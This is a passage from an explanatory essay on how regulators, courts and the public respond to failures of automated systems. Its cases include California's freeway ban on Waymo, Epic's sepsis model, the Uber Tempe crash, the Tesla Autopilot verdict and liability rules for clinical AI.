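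On November 11, the California DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. It called the freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active work zones (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions. It also suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets but continued testing there with specialists behind the wheel (Sataua, *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*, 2026).

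Before the DMV will lift the restriction, Waymo must give it evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operating limits. As of early December 2026, the restriction is still in place, and the DMV has given no date for a decision. Waymo's city-street service continues, with more than half a million trips a week across all its markets, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

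This order was much narrower than the one against Cruise. In April, the DMV had adopted new rules that let it limit how many cars a company may run, and where, how fast and in what weather they may drive. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) calls these limits "targeted operational restrictions".

### Reasons that a crash rate does not answer

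A company is accountable if it tells the authorities about a failure, fixes the cause and accepts limits until the fix works. A company can have a low crash rate and still fail to do these things.

A regulator may act because the company knows about a defect and can correct it. When a human driver enters a closed lane by mistake, other drivers are no more likely to do the same. Waymo's defect was in the software of 3,871 cars, and Waymo could send new software to all of them within two weeks. A low average crash rate is a poor reason to leave the defect unfixed, because the company can fix it without losing the benefits of the rest of the software.

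If the fault returns after the company has promised a fix, the regulator also has reason to doubt the company's tests. In June, Waymo concluded from its internal checks that its cars could go back to freeways. The November incidents suggest that those checks missed something.

Potter reported that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". The fix may have helped a good deal. Waymo's cars are known to have entered work zones 13 times in April and May and three times in the first week of November. Nobody outside Waymo can tell how much the rate fell without knowing how many work zones the cars handled correctly in each period. But even a large improvement would leave road crews in some danger.

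Concealment is different because it undermines the averages themselves, which depend on the companies' own crash reports. Cruise left the dragging out of such a report. The omission hid the most dangerous thing the car had done without changing the number of crashes, and a regulator could reasonably wonder what else Cruise had omitted. Waymo described most of its work-zone incidents in its recall report, and nothing in the public record suggests that it hid any.

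Driverless cars can also obstruct police and emergency crews without hitting anything. If a robotaxi blocks a fire engine for two minutes, the person harmed may be in a burning building several streets away, and the delay is not counted in the robotaxi's crash rate. San Francisco's fire department complained of dozens of such incidents in 2023.

California's new rules require companies to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds. When officials declare an emergency zone, a company has two minutes to order its cars out. The rules also let police send a company a notice when one of its cars commits a moving violation.

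Finally, a regulator may see a serious risk before it has caused a crash. The three entries on November 5 ended without a collision, but by the formula Kalra and Paddock used for deaths, that record is compatible with a chance of collision as high as 63% per entry (1 − 0.05^(1/3)). Even if all 16 known entries since April ended harmlessly, the chance could still be as high as 17%. These limits are probably too low, because several cars entering the same closure provide less information than the same number of separate events.

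The real chance of a crash may be far smaller, but a regulator that waited for one to measure it would be leaving road workers at risk in the meantime.

Different concerns call for different evidence from the company:

| Reason for acting | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| A known, correctable defect | Tests of the fix in the conditions where the fault appeared |
| Failure after a promised fix | An explanation of why the earlier tests missed the problem, and new tests that would have caught it |
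| Concealment | The full records, and checks that don't rely on the company's word |
| Interference with police or emergency crews | A record of encounters with them, including those without contact |
| Risk that hasn't yet produced a crash | A count of near misses and of the times the cars handled the same situation correctly |

California law gives the DMV broad discretion to act on such reasons. It may revoke a permit over an "imminent hazard" or an "unreasonable risk", and the new rules don't define "unreasonable risk", according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. This lets the DMV respond to dangers nobody foresaw when it wrote the rules. But a company can't know in advance how much risk is too much, and a hostile regulator could use the same words against a competent company. Publishing the evidence behind an order would make that abuse easier to detect.

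### Does stopping safer cars cause more injuries?

People who see driverless cars as a public health measure, as Slotkin does, have a serious objection to orders like these. It runs as follows:

1. Driverless cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do.
2. This is also true on the roads where the regulator stops them.
3. When the cars stop, their passengers go back to human drivers.
4. The order prevents less harm than that switch causes.
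5. Therefore the order injures more people than it protects.

There is good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, with an injury rate on city streets about 80% lower. The evidence for Cruise was never good, so a passenger who switched from Cruise to a human driver in October 2023 may not have been any worse off.

The weakest part of the case against the freeway restriction is the premise that the accident figures cover freeways, because Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves them out. Some of the cars' advantages should still carry over to freeways, since the software doesn't get drunk or look at a phone. Paoletto (2026) also reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo tested on California highways for years before it offered rides there.

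But much of Waymo's advantage comes from avoiding crashes at intersections, which freeways hardly have. Based on its published rates, its cars avoided about 840 injury crashes over 271 million miles, about 390 (46%) of them at intersections. The reduction was only 48% for rear-end crashes, which are common on freeways. For freeways, 48% is still a guess, but it is a better starting point than 82%.

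Freeways also make some mistakes more dangerous. A car at 65 miles per hour has nearly seven times as much kinetic energy as the same car at 25. A robotaxi that can't handle a situation can often stop safely on a quiet street, but stopping in a freeway lane may cause a crash.

Only some passengers will go back to human drivers to save time. California's order leaves Waymo's city-street service running, so others will take a slower route in the same kind of car.

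To see how much depends on these assumptions, suppose that the restriction displaces 10 million freeway miles and that human drivers have 1.5 injury crashes per million miles on those freeways. Also assume that Waymos would enter 15 work zones over that distance, and that one entry in ten would injure somebody, in addition to ordinary crashes. Passengers who stay with Waymo would travel 20% farther on city streets, where we assume the cars have their published rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Only the published rate comes from real data.

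| Expected injury crashes | If Waymo's ordinary freeway rate is 80% below the human one | If it equals the human one |
|---|---|---|
| Waymos stay on freeways | 4.5 | 16.5 |
| Passengers switch to human drivers on freeways | 15 | 15 |
| Passengers stay in Waymos on city streets | 8 | 8 |

If Waymo is as good on freeways as on streets, the restriction causes 3.5 to 10.5 extra injury crashes, even after counting the work-zone injuries. If it is no better than a human driver there, the restriction prevents 1.5 to 8.5. With an advantage of about half, the cars would have nine injury crashes on the freeways, slightly more than if everyone took Waymos on city streets but far fewer than if everyone switched to human drivers.

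So the objection could be right about the number of injuries, since work-zone incidents may be too rare to outweigh a large advantage in ordinary driving. But the table counts all injury crashes equally, and a crash into a road crew at 60 miles per hour is more likely to kill someone than most of the crashes Waymo avoids. The table also leaves out the miles robotaxis drive empty.

The objection also assumes Waymo's software won't change. If the restriction leads Waymo to repair the fault sooner, the benefit continues on every later mile, while the harm from the restriction ends when the cars return. A company would also have less reason to fix rare faults if it could avoid any order by citing its average crash rate. This argument supports a temporary restriction with clear conditions for ending it, but not keeping the cars off freeways for years after Waymo has met those conditions.

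A narrower limit, such as keeping the cars off freeways with scheduled construction, would preserve most of the benefit, but only if Waymo knew where the work zones were and kept its cars out of them. Waymo had tried something similar in June, when it changed its operations to identify planned closures better. After November, the DMV had good reason to want proof before trusting that approach again.

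The objection is much stronger for city streets, where Waymo has a long record and a large safety advantage. If the DMV had stopped Waymo's whole service in response to the November incidents, a fault that occurs on freeways would have led hundreds of thousands of passengers to ride with human drivers, whose injury rate is about five times as high.

### The Epic sepsis model

Medicine had a comparable case, but no equivalent of the DMV intervened. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, which makes the electronic records software that many American hospitals use, built a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis about every 15 minutes. It can alert staff when that risk is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

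Epic told hospitals that the model's area under the curve was between 0.76 and 0.83. This measure of accuracy is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Flipping a coin would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They checked the sepsis model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, and found an accuracy of 0.63. At the alert level they studied, the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It would have raised an alert in 18% of stays, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

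Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to tune the model to their own patients before using it. Tuning the alert level changes the number of missed cases and false alarms, but it can't explain the lower accuracy score, because that score, the area under the curve, covers every possible alert level. Epic and the Michigan researchers also differed in how they defined sepsis and when they thought it began, which could explain some of the gap.

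The objection about sending people back to worse drivers also applies to medicine, since without the alerts patients would depend on doctors and nurses alone. The Michigan figures allow an estimate of what those patients would lose. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors hadn't given antibiotics in time. It also flagged about 6,100 stays without sepsis, or roughly 33 false alarms for each patient it might have helped. Whether the alerts are worthwhile depends on what staff do with them and what they neglect while answering them.

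A hospital that used the alerts carefully could do better. In a randomized trial at MetroHealth in Cleveland, published in 2022 by Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues, emergency doctors and pharmacists received the model's alerts for only some patients. Those patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours instead of 3, and they spent more days alive and out of the hospital. The trial was small, with about 600 patients at one hospital, but it measured patient outcomes, which the Michigan study did not. The two results are compatible, since even a mediocre model can help if a pharmacist is ready to act on its alerts. A nationwide ban on the model could therefore have harmed some patients.

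Epic could have withdrawn its sepsis model, and any hospital could have switched off the alerts. The University of Michigan's hospital did so in April 2020, when COVID patients were setting off too many. But to learn how many cases the model missed, a hospital had to run its own study, and few did. The FDA had not reviewed the model before hospitals began using it, and no rule required Epic to report missed cases the way driverless car companies must report crashes.

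Epic therefore responded more slowly than Waymo. Waymo suspended freeway driving the day after its cars entered the Bay Area work zones and decided on a recall within three weeks. Epic overhauled its sepsis model in the fall of 2022, more than a year after the Michigan study. The company changed its definition of when sepsis begins, made the model rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data.

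The original model's reliance on doctors' orders was a serious flaw, because a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection. In 2024, Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, retested it in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. Its accuracy was 0.87 when they counted scores from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.53, barely better than chance, when they used only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, an early sign that doctors suspect sepsis. Much of the model's apparent accuracy came from flagging patients whom doctors were already worried about.

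Federal oversight has changed too. In guidance from September 2022, the FDA listed software that warns of sepsis as an example of a medical device, and in April 2024 it authorized the Sepsis ImmunoScore, another company's AI tool for sepsis. Since January 2025, makers of certified health-record software have had to tell hospitals how they developed and tested the predictive models they supply. In December 2025, the federal health department proposed dropping that requirement.

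These measures help hospitals question a developer's figures before switching a model on. They do less to reveal failures afterward, because hospitals still have to look for missed cases.

### A tool that helps most patients and fails one group

Suppose a hospital network buys software that detects sepsis. Before the purchase, doctors miss 1,000 cases a year, 50 of them in patients on kidney dialysis. With the software they miss 700, but 110 of those are in dialysis patients, because the software misreads their unusual blood results and doctors have come to trust a low risk score. The maker learns of the problem in spring and releases a fix. In the fall, the network finds that dialysis patients are doing no better.

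| | Missed cases in dialysis patients | Missed cases in other patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Tool for everyone | 110 | 590 | 700 |
| Tool for everyone except dialysis patients | 50 | 590 | 640 |

The total supports keeping the tool, but a dialysis patient is more than twice as likely to have sepsis missed as before and gets nothing from the improvement for others. Switching the tool off for everyone would protect the 60 dialysis patients but mean later diagnoses for 360 others. Switching it off only for dialysis patients is better than keeping it on for everyone or switching it off for everyone, as long as doctors go back to examining those patients as carefully as they did before.

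California's restriction on Waymo similarly leaves the cars on city streets but removes them from the roads where they keep failing. A hospital can easily stop using the tool on dialysis patients because it knows who they are. If the tool failed people with an undiagnosed condition, the hospital couldn't exclude them and would have to weigh 360 patients helped against 60 harmed.

If the maker had instead known about the problem with dialysis patients and hidden it, excluding those patients wouldn't be enough. The hospital would have no reason to trust the maker's figures for everyone else, so it should stop using the tool until someone independent had checked those figures.

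## Who is legally responsible when an automated decision does harm

A regulator can take a dangerous car or program out of use, but doing so doesn't compensate the people already hurt. Courts decide who must pay and, occasionally, whom to punish. The woman behind the wheel was the only person convicted after the first killing of a pedestrian by a self-driving test car.

### The test driver in Tempe

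On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental software. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigated the crash. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognized her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a crash was imminent. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard when braking could only lessen the impact, and relied on the driver to act in such emergencies. Vasquez had been looking down for about five seconds and looked up about a second before the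 car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. Phone records showed that she was streaming a television show. Her lawyers said she was looking at a second phone, which had Uber's work messages on it.

The NTSB also criticized Uber. The company had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking and cut the number of employees in each test car from two to one. It rarely checked recordings to see whether its drivers were paying attention. The investigators called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", in which people who monitor a reliable machine stop watching it closely.

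The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber, so a prosecutor from another county decided whether to charge the company. In March 2019, that prosecutor, the Yavapai County Attorney (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. The company had already settled with Herzberg's family. Local prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

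A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human nearest an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failures, which protects the technology. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, a fault Airbus already knew about, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had little practice flying without it. American news coverage focused on the pilots' mistakes.

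The idea only partly fits the Tempe crash, because Elish applies it to people who had limited control. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Vasquez controlled what she did in the last few seconds, and she could have put her phone away. But only Uber could have kept a second person in the car or left the Volvo's emergency brakes on, and those decisions affected how likely a driver's lapse was to kill someone.

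A civil jury can divide blame among the parties by percentage. Criminal courts are poorly suited to this because they must find each defendant guilty or not guilty.

### The Florida verdict against Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died, and he was severely injured.

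McGee settled with the victims' side. In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla owed $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than cover a victim's losses. The verdict was the first by a federal jury on a fatal crash involving Autopilot.

The plaintiffs argued that the car should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, used a camera to check that they were watching the road, and braked for hazards outside its lane. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), four business groups reply that no car in 2019 would have prevented the crash. They add that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system. They also warn that manufacturers will stop adding safety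 features if each one exposes them to lawsuits for not adding more.

The point about the accelerator is a good reason to blame McGee more than Tesla, as the jury did. The argument about what was available in 2019 is weaker. Such features were rare, but General Motors had been selling a car with a driver-monitoring camera and a restriction to mapped highways since 2017.

The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce still listed the appeal as pending that August. In March, a bill that would have limited manufacturers' liability died in a Florida Senate committee, according to Electrek.

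Tesla has settled most similar cases. In September 2026 it settled a suit over a Model S that hit a fire truck in California with Autopilot on, killing the driver (凤凰网, *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判*, 2026). The judge had allowed the plaintiffs to argue that the name "Autopilot" misled customers. Settlements pay victims sooner, but they give other courts and companies little guidance on how far a manufacturer's responsibility extends.

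### How Britain moves responsibility to a company

The British government decided not to leave the question to juries. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes a company responsible for how an approved car drives itself. It works like this:

1. The government authorizes a car to drive itself. The authorization must say how the self-driving feature switches on and off, where and when it may operate, and whether it needs a person on board, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.
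2. Each authorized car has an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or the software developer, which answers for the way it drives.
3. If the feature needs a person on board, that person is the "user-in-charge". While the feature is on, prosecutors can't charge the user-in-charge over how the car drives. The user-in-charge remains responsible for other duties, such as insuring the car.
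4. If the car needs the person to drive, it issues a "transition demand", which gives the user-in-charge a set time to take over. When that time runs out, the immunity ends, even if the person hasn't taken the wheel.

A driverless taxi would have no user-in-charge, so a licensed operator would oversee it instead.

Victims claim compensation from an insurer first. Under an earlier law, passed in 2018, a single insurer covers both the person in the self-driving car and anyone else the car injures, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. After paying, the insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else responsible. The government may also order the authorized company to put right losses that follow from a breach of its duties, according to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a guide by the law firm CMS.

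Under this arrangement, victims don't have to prove that the software was defective, which is a large practical advantage. The insurer has the money and expertise to argue with the manufacturer about the defect. In Florida, more than six years passed between the crash and the verdict, and the appeal has added to the wait.

The immunity would not have helped Vasquez or McGee, because it covers only authorized self-driving features. Uber's software was still in development, and Autopilot was driver assistance. The Act also depends on transition demands giving people enough time to react, because otherwise the user-in-charge becomes responsible for a situation nobody could have prevented from going wrong. Most of the Act needs further regulations before it takes effect.

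### Why existing law fits medical software poorly

A patient harmed by clinical AI can try to sue the doctor, the hospital or the software's maker.

To win a negligence case against a doctor, the patient must show that the doctor provided worse care than a reasonable doctor would have, and that this caused the harm. But a doctor often can't tell why software made a recommendation. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, imagine a doctor whose software recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes, and who doesn't know that the software is less accurate for some ethnic groups. It would be hard to call the doctor careless for not knowing what the maker never disclosed.

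The standard of reasonable care is also changing. Iong (2026) notes in *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* that doctors could eventually be negligent for failing to use accurate software. They could then be sued for following the software's incorrect advice or ignoring its correct advice.

Hospitals usually pay for their employees' negligence, but a court must first find that an employee was negligent. If autonomous clinical AI makes the mistake, there may be no negligent employee. The patient could argue that the hospital chose or monitored the software carelessly, but that is harder to prove than an individual doctor's mistake. Iong reports that some legal scholars would instead give hospitals a duty of care that they can't delegate to a machine.

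Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product, but finding the defect in a complicated program requires expensive experts. In England and Wales, software sold without hardware doesn't appear to count as a product, according to Lawton and colleagues. Ueda, Ochiai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* that lawyers generally read Japan's law as excluding software that customers use online, while the European Union has extended its rules to cover software.

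Even where software counts as a product, a mistake doesn't prove that it is defective. All diagnostic software misses some cases, as the eye-screening program IDx-DR did in its trial. Brake failure in a car shows that something is wrong with the brakes, but a program that misses a disease may be performing exactly as its maker said it would.

### Clinicians as "liability sinks"

Lawton and colleagues argue that doctors will bear most of the liability for clinical AI. A claim against the doctor needs less evidence than a claim against the AI's maker, and the doctor's employer can afford to pay. Guidance from the National Health Service in England also requires a health professional to make the final decision. A doctor could in theory ask the maker to share the cost, but the sales contract may rule that out.

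The hospital or its insurer normally pays the damages, so the doctor loses little money. But the court still has to find the doctor at fault, and doctors involved in serious errors can develop depression and other illnesses. Lawton and colleagues think many doctors will switch the software off.

One proposal is to design software that predicts the results of each treatment instead of recommending one, so that the doctor and patient make a real decision together. This could work well for insulin. It would help less with a brain scan, where the doctor mainly needs to know whether there is blood.

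Machine operators do not always take the blame. Elish describes the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The blame fell mainly on the manufacturer, because the technicians could not see that the machine had malfunctioned. A radiologist who looks at the same scan as the software is more exposed to blame, because jurors can say the radiologist should have seen the problem.

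### What mock jurors think of doctors who disagree with AI

Malpractice cases usually settle privately or take years, so researchers have used mock jurors to study this problem. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues gave more than 1,300 members of the public descriptions of lawsuits against radiologists who had missed either a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned how often the AI made mistakes.

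Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed:

| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist didn't use AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
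| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake every time, but participants were much harsher when the AI had been right. This may be fair, because a correct alert shows that the bleed was detectable and that the radiologist had a warning. But a warning matters less if most warnings are false, as with Epic's sepsis model in the Michigan study. Jurors who see only the case that went to court don't learn about the false alarms that the doctor correctly ignored.

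In a later experiment, researchers told 282 people about a brain bleed that AI had flagged and a radiologist had missed, and varied when the radiologist read the scan. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the only reading came after the AI's alert. That fell to 53% when the radiologist read the scan both before and after the alert, according to Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026). The extra reading made the radiologist look more careful, although the radiologist still missed the bleed.

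Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, thinks radiologists now have too many reasons not to disagree with AI. A radiologist can order another test even after judging an alert to be false, which worries the patient, who also pays part of the cost.

An experiment on treatment decisions had similar results. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) described a cancer patient whose chemotherapy dose had harmed her. In two versions of the story, the doctor gave a nonstandard dose. American adults rated the decision 5.16 out of 7 for reasonableness if AI had recommended that dose, but 4.74 if AI had recommended the standard one. Among German physicians, the gap was about three-quarters of a point. The physicians' views matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts to judge malpractice.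 Other German adults rated the two decisions almost the same.

These differences are modest, and every group's average was above the middle of the scale. The participants in all these experiments read only short summaries. Real jurors, who hear testimony and deliberate for hours, might be less swayed by the AI's answer. Still, the American results suggest that a doctor who is unsure is legally safer agreeing with the software, which is a bad incentive for someone whose job is to catch its mistakes.

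### Other ways to assign liability

A maker can agree to take responsibility. The company behind IDx-DR accepts liability for the software's diagnoses when clinics use it as intended, and carries malpractice insurance. This probably helps it sell the product, because a family doctor who can't interpret retinal photographs has little reason to accept responsibility for a diagnosis based on them.

In 2014, the law professor David Vladeck proposed that when a driverless car crashes and nobody can explain why, the companies that built it should share liability without proof that any of them was at fault. In medicine, the hospital and the software maker could be jointly liable in the same way. A patient could then collect full damages from either one, and the two would divide the cost between them.

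Under no-fault compensation, a fund or compulsory insurance pays the patient without proof of negligence. Ueda and colleagues recommend considering this model for medicine, and Japanese officials have discussed it for self-driving cars. The fund could later recover money from whoever was responsible. New Zealand already compensates people injured by medical treatment without requiring proof of fault.

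Some legal theorists would make the AI itself liable, as a kind of legal person. Iong rejects the idea, and no country has adopted it. Software has no money, so its owners or insurers would still have to pay, and the people who built it might escape blame.

To see how these rules differ, suppose a woman arrives at a hospital with signs of a stroke. A clot-dissolving drug might help her, but it could be disastrous if her brain is bleeding, so she has a CT scan. The scan shows a small bleed, but she gets the drug anyway and suffers permanent brain damage.

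| Rule | Software and radiologist both miss the bleed | Radiologist rejects a correct alert | Software clears the scan alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The hospital pays if a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed | The hospital probably pays | The hospital pays only if it chose or ran the software carelessly |
| Product liability | The maker pays if she proves a defect | The maker pays nothing | The maker pays if she proves a defect |
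| The maker accepts liability for autonomous decisions | Same as under existing law | Same as under existing law | The maker pays |
| Joint strict liability | The hospital and maker share the cost | The hospital and maker share the cost | The hospital and maker share the cost |
| No-fault compensation | The fund pays | The fund pays | The fund pays |

Under existing law, the woman could get no compensation if the software worked alone, because the hospital may have been careful and she may be unable to prove a defect. She could be compensated if the maker accepts liability, but that solution applies only to autonomous clinical AI. Joint strict liability covers every version of the case, but it makes the maker help pay damages even when a radiologist ignored the software's correct alert, unless the maker's contract with the hospital provides otherwise.

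A no-fault fund would probably pay soonest. It would still have to decide how much of the brain damage came from the drug, because the bleed might have disabled her anyway. Attributing harm is a bigger problem in medicine than on the roads, where most victims were healthy before the crash. Ueda and colleagues caution that patients' bodies and priorities vary more than the physical conditions a car must handle. If every hospital and maker paid the same amount into the fund, they would have less financial reason to prevent errors.

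### Should liability follow control?

Many of these proposals rest on the idea that whoever controls a decision should be liable for it. It seems unfair to blame people for things they couldn't prevent, and making them pay does little to prevent the next accident. The British Act follows this principle by making a company responsible when its software is driving.

"Control" can mean the formal power to decide or the practical ability to prevent harm. If courts look only at formal power, a maker can avoid liability by having a doctor approve every result, however little time the doctor has to check it. Lawton and colleagues note that makers already have another reason to do this, because software that supports a clinician's decision is cheaper and quicker to bring to market than software that makes diagnoses.

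Suppose a program reads 100,000 brain scans a year and misses 50 bleeds, each of which causes $1 million of harm. The maker could halve the number of misses by spending $10 million. If the maker is liable for every miss, it will spend the money, because it would save $25 million in damages in the first year. Now suppose hurried doctors review the program's reports but catch only five of the 50 misses. If the hospital is liable for the other 45, the maker saves nothing by improving its software.

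Hospitals could solve this problem by paying more for better software, but only if they knew how often each program was wrong, and few of them checked this for Epic's sepsis model.

Putting all the liability on makers creates a different problem. Suppose doctors working without the program would miss 100 bleeds, but patients would win compensation in only 20 of those cases, because many misses aren't negligent and many patients never sue. At $1 million per case, the doctors' errors would cost the hospital $20 million. A strictly liable maker would pay $50 million for software that harmed half as many people, and it would have to raise its prices to cover the cost. The hospital might then reject the safer software because the doctors' mistakes would cost it less.

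This is a better version of the business groups' argument that liability discourages innovation. It is a good reason to compensate patients on the same terms whether a doctor or a program made the mistake. It doesn't justify protecting makers from lawsuits, since the $50 million goes to injured patients who would otherwise bear the loss. A no-fault fund could provide equal compensation and charge hospitals and makers according to their error rates, so that they still had a reason to improve.

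Where doctors do review the software's output, courts could ask who set their working conditions. A radiologist who has time to read a scan independently, and who knows how often the software is wrong, can fairly be held responsible for rejecting a correct alert without good reason. If the hospital expects that radiologist to approve hundreds of scans an hour, the hospital should bear most of the liability for what gets missed. A maker that wants protection because a doctor makes the final decision should have to show that doctors using the software can catch the software's mistakes. A clause in the terms of use that leaves the final judgment to the doctor shouldn't be enough, and Ueda and colleagues think it may already be insufficient in Japan.

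## Why the public asks more of machines than of people

Regulators and courts deal with a machine after something has gone wrong, but the public decides whether to use it at all. Most Americans don't want to ride in a driverless car, even though Waymo's have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Some may think the cars are more dangerous. Others may accept that the cars are safer and still want more safety from a machine than from a person, and only they are holding machines to a stricter standard.

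### What people tell pollsters

For YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), pollsters asked 1,112 American citizens in May, "Which do you think is currently safer to ride in?" The choices were "a car driven by an average person" and "a driverless car". They then varied the question:

| Comparison with a driverless car | Human driver safer | Driverless car safer | No difference or not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
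| Riding with an average person | 65% | 7% | 27% |
| Riding in a car "driven by you" | 72% | 8% | 21% |
| Meeting the car at a crosswalk | 61% | 11% | 27% |
| Riding with an average person in 50 years | 34% | 30% | 36% |

YouGov asked about driverless cars in general, and nobody can calculate a crash rate for Tesla's or Zoox's. If it had asked only about Waymo's cars on city streets, the 65% would almost certainly be wrong.

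In February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car. *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports that 71% would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable. Among people who had ridden in one, 40% would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of those who hadn't. *America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala) describes a similar gap in a survey of 8,567 adults. About 72% of past riders would feel at least somewhat comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of everyone else.

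People who are already comfortable with driverless cars are more likely to order a robotaxi, so comparing riders with non-riders can't establish that a ride reduces fear. Only 7% of the adults in Batur and Pendyala's survey had ridden in a driverless car, while about 20% had never done so but were comfortable anyway, and the riders could have come mostly from people like them. To find out what a ride changes, researchers would have to question the same people before and after their first one.

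Three-quarters of adults wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong, and as many wanted communities to have a say in how AI is used in transportation. On these questions, past riders answered about the same as other adults.

Few people have ridden in a driverless car yet, even where the cars are common. In Los Angeles County, 5% of 1,280 residents surveyed had recently used a driverless taxi, according to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). In Britain, 73% of people are also uneasy about self-driving cars, according to YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*.

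*Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) gives the latest figures on medicine, from a Pew survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. Of those surveyed, 60% were uncomfortable with AI being used in their own care for things like diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. Pew also asked whether AI should do certain tasks alone, with a human making the final review, or not at all. About a quarter would let AI translate for a patient alone, but only 5% would let it decide insurance claims alone.

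Yet only 36% thought using AI this way would worsen patients' health, and 37% thought it would improve it. So at least 24% of adults must be uncomfortable with AI in their care without expecting it to harm patients' health. Some may have other worries, since about half thought AI would damage the relationship between patients and doctors.

In medicine too, people who are more familiar with AI tend to approve of it more. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, 80% of patients who called themselves experts on AI liked the idea of hospitals using it to help with diagnosis, compared with 46% of those who knew nothing about it. Slotkin says that more than 90% of patients who have had AI-assisted screening are satisfied. But most people who go for screening learn that they are healthy, which would leave them satisfied with almost any method.

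### How much safer a car has to be

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, tested the stricter standard directly by asking 1,745 Americans how much safer than the average driver a ride would have to be before they would take it. Half answered about a self-driving taxi and half about a human Uber or Lyft driver. The scale ran from 0%, meaning as many accidents as the average driver, to 100%, meaning none. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than average, the level at which RAND's researchers found that early release would save lives.

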